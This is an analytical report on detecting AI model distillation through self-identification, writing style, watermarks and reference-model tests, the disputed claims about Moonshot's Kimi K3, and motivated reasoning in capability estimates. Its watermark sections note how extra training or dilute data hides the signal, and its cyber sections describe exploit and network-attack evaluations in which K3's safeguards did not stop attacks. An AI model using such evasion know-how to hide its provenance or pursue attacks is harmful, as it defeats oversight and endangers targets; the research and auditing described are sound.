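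A leading question makes a model more likely to misidentify itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude it was. It typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it.

A model that names itself correctly may still have learned from another model's answers. Microsoft openly used GPT models' output to train Phi-4, but Phi-4 did not get the highest score on the identity test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025). The researchers think its developers carefully chose the training examples about its identity.

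If 35% of distilled models and 25% of other models misname themselves, a reader who thought there was a 30% chance that a model was distilled should raise that estimate to only about 38% after seeing the model call itself Claude.

Writing style is more informative. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models which lab's model had written a story, news article or opinion piece. The texts came from 34 models made by 11 labs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35% of the others. The guessing models usually mistook texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's and texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

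Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the reason. Alternatively, Opus may have been trained on much more text by famous models and fall back on a familiar name when it doesn't recognise a style. In the same study, it identified none of 91 stories by human authors unfamiliar to it. But guessing familiar names wouldn't explain why it links Kimi with Claude and Qwen with GPT so consistently, so the styles probably do resemble each other, whatever the cause.

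### AI text on the web

A developer can train on a rival's answers without collecting any on purpose. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT and Claude answers online, and developers train on web pages. In the revised version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied including them deliberately.

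That explanation serves DeepSeek's interests, but it is plausible. If other AI models had written 0.5% of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 would have trained on 74 billion tokens of their text. It could then repeat a rival's phrases, and even call itself by the rival's name, without anyone at DeepSeek having opened an account with that rival to collect its answers. A useful test therefore has to distinguish deliberate training on a rival's answers from training on web pages that happen to contain them.

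### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally good next words and uses a random number to pick one. Anthropic's software instead calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices follow the pattern.

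A student trained on such text picks up the pattern faintly. In a simple kind of watermark, the key marks half of the suitable words in each context as favoured. Ordinary text uses favoured words about 50% of the time, while a student might use them 50.5% of the time. In 10,000 choices, the student would use 50 more than expected, which is only one standard deviation and could easily be chance. In a million choices, it would use 5,000 more, which is ten standard deviations.

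*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, presents a more sensitive test. The researchers generated watermarked solutions to mathematics problems with a teacher model, then trained 1,200 student models of 24 different designs on them. The standard training set contained only 1,900 solutions. They then collected about a million tokens of text from each student.

The test calculates how a separate small model's weights would have to change to make a student's text more likely. It does the same for text the teacher wrote with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. It then removes the changes that models share and checks which key's text is the one whose remaining changes best match the student's. As in the shuffling test for shared weights, chance alone would put the real key ahead of all 999 decoys once in 1,000 tests.

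With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the test detected 79% of the students when the watermark used a window of one token, and 45% when it used three. An older method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. In a separate check, the new test flagged none of 50 students that had learned only from unmarked answers.

A match would therefore be strong evidence. With a 45% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a match would raise a reader's belief from 30% to over 99%, while the lack of one would lower it only to about 19%.

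In practice, a negative result would mean even less. When at most 10% of a student model's training examples had the watermark, the harder version of the test did no better than chance. Further training on other worked examples also hid most of the signal, though reinforcement learning did not. When applied to code or conversation, the test missed nearly all the student models trained on mathematics.

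The test also works only if the teacher's owner watermarked the answers, kept the key and generated text with the decoys. A dishonest owner could search for a key that happens to match. To prevent this, the owner should publish a hash of the key in advance, as with the order of training data, and let a neutral auditor run the test.

This method probably can't settle the 2026 accusations. Anthropic announced the watermark for future models on 14 August, months after the campaigns it had reported. The watermark is also sparser in code, which was a main target of MiniMax's alleged campaign. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says regulators, independent researchers, the media and some other organisations can already use its detector. But the detector checks whether Claude helped write a passage, which is easier than finding out whether another model learned from Claude.

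Watermarked Claude text will also spread across the web, so a future model could learn the pattern innocently. The test fails below 10%, so thinly scattered text probably wouldn't trigger it. A provider could distinguish innocent learning from deliberate distillation more reliably by using a different key for suspicious accounts. The joint advisory similarly recommends that providers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing why. A second watermark key could leave the quality of answers unchanged.

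te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the watermark in the teacher's weights, so that it would survive even if someone stole the model. They detected it in about 80% of cases after distillation, with a 1% false-alarm rate. That method also needs the owner's secret and the owner's own copies of the model.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A second paper from 2026 avoids the need for a watermark. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of the same model. They give both versions the answers of several possible teachers and measure how surprising each version finds them, based on the probability it gives each token. The score for a teacher is:

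score = earlier version's surprise − suspect's surprise

| Possible teacher | Earlier version's surprise | Suspect's surprise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

In this invented example, the suspect model assigns higher probability to B's answers than to A's, but so did its earlier version, perhaps because B's writing is simple. The suspect has become much better at predicting A's answers, so it more likely learned from A.

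Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models and kept the 19 that had improved. Their method chose the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. When they used the student's surprisal without comparing it to the earlier version's, they identified the teacher less than 30% of the time. The method was also right about all seven publicly released students they tested, six of which DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1. With only seven cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 65%, at 95% confidence.

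A test that picks the likeliest teacher from a list will always name one, even if the model had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore call a model distilled only if the top candidate beats the runner-up by a set margin on two sets of questions, with the same winner on both. They chose the margin using models whose history they knew, so the false-alarm rate depends on how closely a new suspect resembles those models. Chang and colleagues instead use decoy keys to fix the rate in advance.

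The teacher's owner doesn't have to cooperate, because the tester can collect the teacher's answers through the public service. But the tester needs the suspect model's token probabilities and an earlier version of the suspect that hadn't learned from the same teacher. The test's accuracy fell to zero when the teacher's reasoning was hidden, which is a serious limitation because American companies often show only a summary of their models' reasoning. Comparing the two versions also can't fully remove the effect of AI text on the web, since the later version may have been trained on newer pages that contain more of it.

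One of the paper's authors works for OpenAI, which would benefit from a convincing test. But the code is public, and the team also examined OpenAI's own gpt-oss. The method's best match for the teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, so it doesn't only point to American teachers.

### Linking the logs to the model

A company that suspects distillation could use its logs to test whether a rival trained on particular answers from its model. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilled models answer with unusual certainty when given questions they were trained on. Anthropic could give a Kimi model questions from the suspicious accounts, mixed with similar questions the accounts never sent. If Kimi answered the logged questions with much more certainty, Moonshot would probably have trained it on them. But Moonshot might have trained it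 on its own answers to those questions, so Anthropic would also have to check whether Kimi's answers resembled Claude's.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, tried a version of this with small models. They trained 50 models on a Qwen teacher model's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same 500 questions, then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning. Combining results across questions separated the two groups completely, although any single question barely distinguished them. The test caught every model trained on the teacher's reasoning, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

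The suspect models had the same starting model and training method as the comparison models, which makes the test unrealistically easy. Training 100 comparison models at the scale of Kimi K3 would also be far too expensive.

### How much could 16 million exchanges help?

If each exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. If AI models had written 0.5% of V3's training data, that portion would be 74 billion tokens, more than twice as many. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would contain 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the training data.

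These percentages may understate the answers' importance. Developers use trillions of tokens in pre-training, but far fewer in post-training, where a model learns to reason carefully and use tools. Post-training took only about 0.2% of V3's chip time. DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, and Anthropic's report describes about 20 times as many exchanges. Researchers have improved strong models with as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples.

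A developer can also choose hard questions, discard the wrong answers and reuse the rest. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Even very short exchanges can be valuable. If Claude grades a student model's answers, each grade may be a single number, but thousands of them can guide the student's reinforcement learning.

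Small training sets probably work best when the student model already has most of the ability being taught. The teacher model may then save the developer a few months of trial and error but provide only what the developer could have found alone.

MiniMax's behaviour suggests it expected a real benefit. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. At 2,000 tokens each and Opus 4.6's output price, 13 million exchanges would cost up to $650,000. A company wouldn't spend that much on answers it thought useless, but it might for a modest improvement.

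### Is distillation the core of the Chinese strategy?

The three American agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. CyberScoop reports that the agencies based this mainly on the scale of the campaigns. But a company can collect a great deal of data that contributes little to its model. Even 100 billion collected tokens would be less than 1% of V3's training text. The agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish, such as intercepted plans, but readers have no way to know.

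Anthropic made the milder claim that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. It argued that those advances therefore don't show that export controls have failed. Anthropic supports the controls, and its report doesn't measure how much the answers helped.

The White House had been more cautious in an April memo. In it, science adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns could not reproduce the full abilities of American models but did let foreign companies sell similar ones for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

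China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, Chen and Li reported in the state-run *Global Times*. They added that the advisory provided no evidence. Distillation is common, and the American agencies acknowledge that it is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But this doesn't answer the allegation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the providers' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

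The ministry's own accusation against American companies is no better documented. In the July statement that CNA quoted, the ministry began with "It is understood that" and named no companies. The accusation is plausible, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many strong models. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation, so an American company that distilled R1 would not be breaking DeepSeek's rules.

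Toner told the senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, but that public information didn't show how much it helped. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even primary reason they keep up with American companies, and warned against assuming that their progress rests only on theft. Her evidence of collection came largely from the American companies, so it doesn't independently confirm their reports. Her testimony also predates the accusation against Alibaba and the joint advisory.

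Her judgement still fits the public evidence best. DeepSeek's published improvements to model design and training are real, and other researchers have reproduced parts of its reinforcement-learning method. The two people who disputed the American official's account to Reuters also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, though they may have wanted to defend the Chinese developers' work. Nobody has published a measurement that rules out a larger role.

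### Measuring the benefit

The most direct way to measure how much a developer benefited from a rival's answers would be to train the same model twice, once with those answers and once with the best substitute the developer could otherwise have used, such as answers from its own models. Without a substitute, the comparison would exaggerate how much the developer depended on the rival.

Suppose MiniMax trained one version of a model on Claude's answers and another on the same number of answers from an open-weight model. If the first scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale and the second scored 742, the 58-point difference would equal about one month of progress at the American frontier. A 350-point difference would equal about six months and would support the agencies' view. MiniMax would have to repeat the training several times to make sure the difference wasn't due to chance.

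Even this experiment could miss an indirect benefit. If Claude's answers had improved an earlier MiniMax model, which then generated training data for the next one, both versions in the experiment would have benefited from Claude. To rule this out, MiniMax would have to go back to a model from before it collected the answers and rebuild everything that followed, which would be much more expensive.

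MiniMax has the data for such an experiment but little reason to publish a result that might embarrass it. Academic researchers can run smaller versions with open-weight students, but a small student may gain much more from a strong teacher than a model already close to the frontier would. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes tracing parts of a student's reasoning back to its teacher and says this can partly identify how much the teacher contributed. Tracing still wouldn't show what the student could have done without the teacher.

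Analysts could also watch what happens when providers block a developer's access. If Chinese models then fell further behind, that would suggest they had depended heavily on American answers. Anthropic said in February that it was strengthening its defences, but by July CAISI's estimate of the gap had narrowed from eight months to six. This is only weak evidence against heavy dependence, because CAISI had changed its tests and the largest distillation campaign Anthropic says it knows of took place that spring.

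## The disputed claims about Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off disputes about capability, distillation and chips within a week of its launch in July 2026. Moonshot said K3 could compete with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced AI model widely on sale. A White House official said Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build K3 and had probably trained its models on restricted Nvidia chips. Moonshot sold access to K3 before publishing the weights, so outsiders initially had to judge these claims without them.

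| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users after the US government applies export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 22 July | White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
| 23 July | British and American testing agencies publish a joint cyber assessment of K3 |
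| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, which it has since released |
| 8 September | Three US agencies list Fable 5 among the models Moonshot allegedly distilled |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes a report on misuse of Claude that covers distillation |

Nearly everyone who spoke in July had a stake in the answer.

| Claim | Who spoke | What they stood to gain | Public evidence by the end of July |
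|---|---|---|---|
| K3 competes with Fable 5 | Moonshot | Customers and investors | Moonshot's scores, Artificial Analysis's tests and the cyber assessment |
| Moonshot distilled Fable 5 | US officials; a Moonshot employee and China's commerce ministry disputed it | Support for tighter controls on one side, escape from sanctions on the other | The two models' release dates |
| Moonshot used restricted chips | Kratsios; the Chinese embassy rejected his accusations | The same | Kratsios's statement |

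### How close K3 came to Fable 5

*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Moonshot described K3 as performing "competitively" with Fable 5 and said it had "substantially outperformed" Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Lenz, an automated fact-checking service, CNBC reported that Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Both reports can be right only if Moonshot was talking about different tests.

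On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several benchmarks, K3 scored 57 points and Fable 5 scored 60. That three-point deficit fits the more modest version of the claim, because "competitively" doesn't specify a margin. The Axios headline "China just erased America's AI lead", which Lenz also lists, went well beyond what CNBC said Moonshot had claimed.

Moonshot had good reasons to exaggerate. It charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $50 for Fable 5 and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4, so it needed buyers to believe that K3 was much better than other Chinese models. Gordon also reported that investors had valued the company at over $20 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. But Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within eleven days, after which anyone could have exposed a false score.

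K3 looked much weaker in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes two tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting them. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In the second test, called The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and attempts a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

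| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Network attack, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

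Chance can't explain the difference in code execution. A model that failed all 41 tasks could have a true success rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence, far below the American models' 49%. The network attack result is less precise, because one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is therefore a better guide to how K3 compares.

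### Why the scores don't conflict

A general index can hide a large weakness in one subject. Suppose an index averaged ten tests, and K3 matched its rival on nine but scored 32% against 76% on the tenth. K3's overall score would be only 4.4 points lower. Artificial Analysis's index has a different make-up, but K3 could similarly trail Fable 5 by three points overall and be far behind at writing exploits.

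The comparisons also involved different products. Moonshot compared K3 with Fable 5 as Anthropic sells it, whereas the agencies switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the agencies' tests. A customer who wanted help with an exploit might therefore have got further with K3 than with Fable 5, even though the model behind Fable 5 was probably much better at the task.

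Easy security tasks may not show a difference between the models. Anthropic asked eight other models, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, to produce one exploit demonstration, and all of them could. Anthropic had a reason to publicise this, because it was trying to show that Fable 5 had revealed nothing dangerous and that the export controls were unnecessary. But the result fits the agencies' finding that K3 fell behind mainly in the later stages of an attack.

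### The limits of the cyber assessment and later tests

The agencies called their results preliminary and said the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a selective set of tests. They based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. AISI had recently used 70 narrow cyber tests to compare open and closed models, and planned to test K3 "on this same basis" once the weights were out, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

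The agencies also warned that the simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, triggering security alerts carried no penalty, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. K3's one complete attack shows that it can break into a small, badly defended network if given initial access, but not how it would do against a company with a security team.

The Commerce Department's stake in the result is less of a concern here because the British institute also took part. The agencies also reported that K3 completed an attack and outperformed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model they had rated best at cyber tasks in June.

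TechInformed confirmed that Moonshot later published the weights and a technical report. The security company Irregular then ran K3 on its own servers with different tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, in the company's tests, K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires models to find new flaws in real software. Irregular concluded that the best closed models still had a clear advantage on the hardest tasks.

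These results agree with the agencies' findings, which came from different tests, and Moonshot had no control over the servers. They also give a rough idea of how far K3 lags behind closed models. Irregular says closed models first solved CyScenarioBench tasks in early 2026. If that means January to March, K3 reached the same point about four to six months later, which is close to the four-to-seven-month lag AISI had found for earlier open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks. However, one solved task shows only that K3 can succeed, and the first closed models may have improved a great deal since then.

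AISI had warned that its figure did not predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jump in cyber ability seen in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. K3's results suggest that open-weight models had not matched it by July.

By late July, an impartial reader could have concluded that K3 was close to the frontier on general tasks and well behind it at hacking. Irregular's tests strengthen the conclusion about hacking, but the one about general tasks still rests mainly on Moonshot's scores and Artificial Analysis's index. By December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications included an item on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, but its only item on K3 was the preliminary cyber assessment.

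### Could Moonshot have used Fable 5 in time?

Kratsios wrote on X that "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which switched between access methods to avoid detection. But Chow (2026) pointed out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that he presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to develop K3.

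The best-known reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic post, which said that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". China's commerce ministry also cited the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated.

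Xian's starting date is wrong. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Amazon's cloud business offered it to all its customers that day (AWS, 2026). Three days later, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. Bove (2026) confirms that global access returned on 1 July.

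K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5's first release, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 of those days. The three days in June before the suspension matter most, because Moonshot could have spent the suspension training on any answers it had already collected.

Three days could have been enough for Moonshot to collect a useful set of answers. At the rate Anthropic alleges for the Alibaba campaign, roughly 650,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected nearly two million before the suspension. DeepSeek used about 800,000 answers to distil R1, and buying that many would have cost Moonshot roughly $80,000 at 2,000 tokens each.

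Training on them would not have taken long either. According to Irregular, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The usual rule for training compute gives:

6 × 104 billion × 1.6 billion tokens ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 800 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek achieved when training V3. Even at a tenth of that speed, 1,000 chips would finish in about eight hours. Moonshot would also have needed time to filter the answers and test the result, but it had more than a month after 12 June.

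The timing does rule out the strongest version of the accusation, that K3 learned most of its general knowledge from Fable 5's answers. Pre-training a model of K3's size takes weeks or months, so Moonshot had almost certainly done most of it before anyone could buy access to Fable 5. Training on those answers near the end could still have improved K3's programming or use of tools, and Kratsios's wording is broad enough to cover that.

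Another rumour held that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress that K3 might have distilled an unfinished Anthropic model. Distilling an unfinished model would have avoided the timing problem. Lenz found no report that Amodei had said this and traced the story to a joke in a YouTube video.

### The evidence that Moonshot distilled Fable 5

Moonshot could have learned from Claude without using Fable 5. Anthropic's February accusation against it concerned earlier Claude models. The accusation makes it more believable that Moonshot would try to collect Fable 5's answers, but it also gives another explanation for the resemblance that Desai and colleagues found between K3's writing and Claude's.

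The American accusations also included a claim about watermarks. Anthropic's public statements give little support to the idea that Fable 5's ordinary text carried one in July. When the company announced its text watermark in August, it was still working to add one to models already on sale. Anthropic could have secretly marked its answers to suspicious accounts, but such a marker would be weak evidence until an outside auditor had examined it.

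The Decoder argued that the cyber results support the accusation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable 5's answers would pick up general skills but not hacking skills. That is possible, but K3 might well have shown the same pattern without any distillation. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also much weaker at computer security than at mathematics, and the American models had recently made a large jump in cyber ability. If a reader thinks this pattern had an 80% chance of appearing with distillation and a 60% chance without it, the cyber results should raise a 30% belief that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to only about 36%.

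Shen reports that some experts defended Moonshot by calling the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noting that a model's output isn't copyrighted. None of this addresses whether Moonshot used distillation, though whether distillation counts as theft does matter for sanctions. Their complaint that officials had offered no justification was stronger.

Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, two days after the joint advisory named Fable 5. The report covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), it names Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers accused of copying Anthropic's models. Kratsios, the three agencies and Anthropic may all have relied on Anthropic's logs, so their accusations may not corroborate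 one another.

In July, an impartial reader could have thought it likely that Moonshot had collected answers from Claude at some point, but been unsure whether it had used answers from Fable 5. The September statements make it somewhat more likely that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, but they don't show how much those answers helped K3.

Now that the weights are public, an auditor could measure how well K3 predicts the Fable 5 answers in Anthropic's logs, using the earlier Kimi K2.7 as a control. If only K3 predicts them unusually well, Moonshot probably trained it on them.

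### The servers in Thailand

Kratsios's claim about chips was more specific but came with even less evidence. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and that this was "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

Some coverage left out the word "likely". A reposted version of Stan's article is headlined *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), although Kratsios had not said he knew that Moonshot used the chips for K3. Park wrote that Moonshot had accessed the servers "from Thailand", so the servers themselves could have been in another country. These details could affect whether Moonshot broke the law, since buying restricted servers is a different act from renting time on someone else's.

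Kratsios also did not say how many chips there were, which matters because a few dozen servers in Thailand could have run experiments or served customers but could hardly have pre-trained K3. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, pre-training would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice as much as V4 Pro. The estimates for V4 Pro, scaled up, imply that a run of the same length would have needed about 4,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips.

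Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. Silence from a company facing an investigation is weak evidence, because its lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing whether or not the accusations were true. Park reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", which it would probably have said either way. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that America should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, and his argument doesn't address where the servers were.

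American officials could have learned about the servers from customs records, Nvidia's suppliers or intelligence, so an impartial reader in July had reason to take their claim seriously. The officials also had a motive to make it, because K3 had arrived about six months before analysts expected a Chinese model to match Fable 5, and smuggled chips would help explain why export controls had not prevented this. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the government was investigating both the chips and the use of Fable 5's answers, which shows that officials thought the claims were worth pursuing but not that they had proved them.

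A Blackwell fingerprint in K3's published weights would support the claim that Moonshot had access to such chips, but not that they were in Thailand. Investigators would need the Thai data centre's customer and power records to find out who used the servers, how many there were, and whether they ran long enough to train K3.

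## Motivated reasoning about rivals' capabilities

An American official who says smuggled chips explain Kimi K3 may sincerely believe it, and so may a Moonshot engineer who credits clever design. Wanting a claim to be true changes which evidence people look for and how strictly they judge it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It can be harder to deal with than lying because people who do it think they are being objective.

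### How people reach the conclusions they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that they would have remembered different ones if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. They accept the conclusion only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. An executive at an American AI company might therefore come to believe that K3 owes its success to Claude's answers, but not that K3 can't write software.

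Every method of checking AI models has real weaknesses, which leaves plenty of room for motivated reasoning. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 trailed the frontier by eight months, but it imputed the computer-security score. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, based on public tests that may be contaminated. Both weaknesses are fair grounds for objection, but someone who raises only the one that counts against the estimate they dislike is probably biased.

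In the best-known experiment on motivated reasoning, in 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither finding had the better method overall. The students rated how convincing each study was, from −8 to 8.

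| Students | Study finding that the penalty deters murder | Study finding that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents | −2.1 | 0.1 |

The students criticised the study they disagreed with for good scientific reasons, such as a small sample or missing controls, but were more forgiving of the one they agreed with. After reading both, each side reported being more sure of its original view. Kunda points out that when students had seen only one study's result, and no criticisms of it, their views moved towards it even if they disliked it. They rejected unwelcome evidence only once they had a way to refute it.

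### Bias or reasonable doubt?

The students may not have been biased. A person with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist would suspect a faulty instrument before accepting that energy had vanished.

Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Chinese models trail American ones by more than six months. Suppose also that half of all tests are well made and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the other half are no better than a coin toss. If a test shows a smaller gap, the reader should put the chance that it was well made at only 26%. If it shows a larger gap, the chance is 62%. So even a reader who doesn't care which result is true would rate the test that supports their belief as more than twice as likely to be well made.

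The same arithmetic limits how far the reader can reasonably discount the unwelcome result. It should still lower the reader's belief from 90% to 79%, and an equally good test with the opposite result should bring it back to 90%. In this simple case, mixed evidence never leaves the reader more certain than before, yet the students said they had become more certain. However, they were reporting their own change of mind, which people do badly. When Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the death-penalty experiment with a much larger sample and measured opinions directly, they found that people on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. The finding that people judge unwelcome studies more harshly is therefore better supported than the finding that mixed evidence makes opposing sides disagree more.

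Kunda tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, using an article that claimed caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men's views did not depend on their caffeine intake, although men presumably had much the same prior beliefs about caffeine. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as mild. Prior beliefs can't easily explain either result, so wishes probably have an effect of their own.

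Expertise does not reliably protect against motivated reasoning. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how values affect beliefs, told Discover in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want. An AI researcher knows more ways to criticise a benchmark than a politician does, but can be just as selective in using them.

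### The missile gap

Governments have made the same kind of mistake about rivals' weapons. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* puts the actual number at four.

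The agencies disagreed in ways that matched their interests. The 1960 forecasts below come from a May 1961 memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*.

| Source | Missiles by mid-1961 | Missiles by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual number | 4 | No more than 209 |

The Air Force ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, so it would have received much of any money spent on catching up. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for the same defence budget, gave the lowest figures. This pattern suggests self-interest, but the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* cautions that firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives are difficult to reach. State Department analysts, who had no missiles to buy, gave estimates nearly as high as the Air Force's. The Army and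 Navy's lower figures may also partly reflect self-interest, though they proved more accurate.

The agencies' arguments are better evidence of bias than the totals. Soviet missile tests paused for a long time in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force took this as a sign that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy correctly thought it meant the missile had problems.

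By August 1960, US intelligence agencies could not positively identify any operational Soviet missile launch site away from the test range. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an estimate published by the State Department, says that direct evidence was insufficient and that the agencies relied partly on reasoning about Soviet strategy. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". If the Soviets had been deploying hundreds of missiles, there should have been more signs of it.

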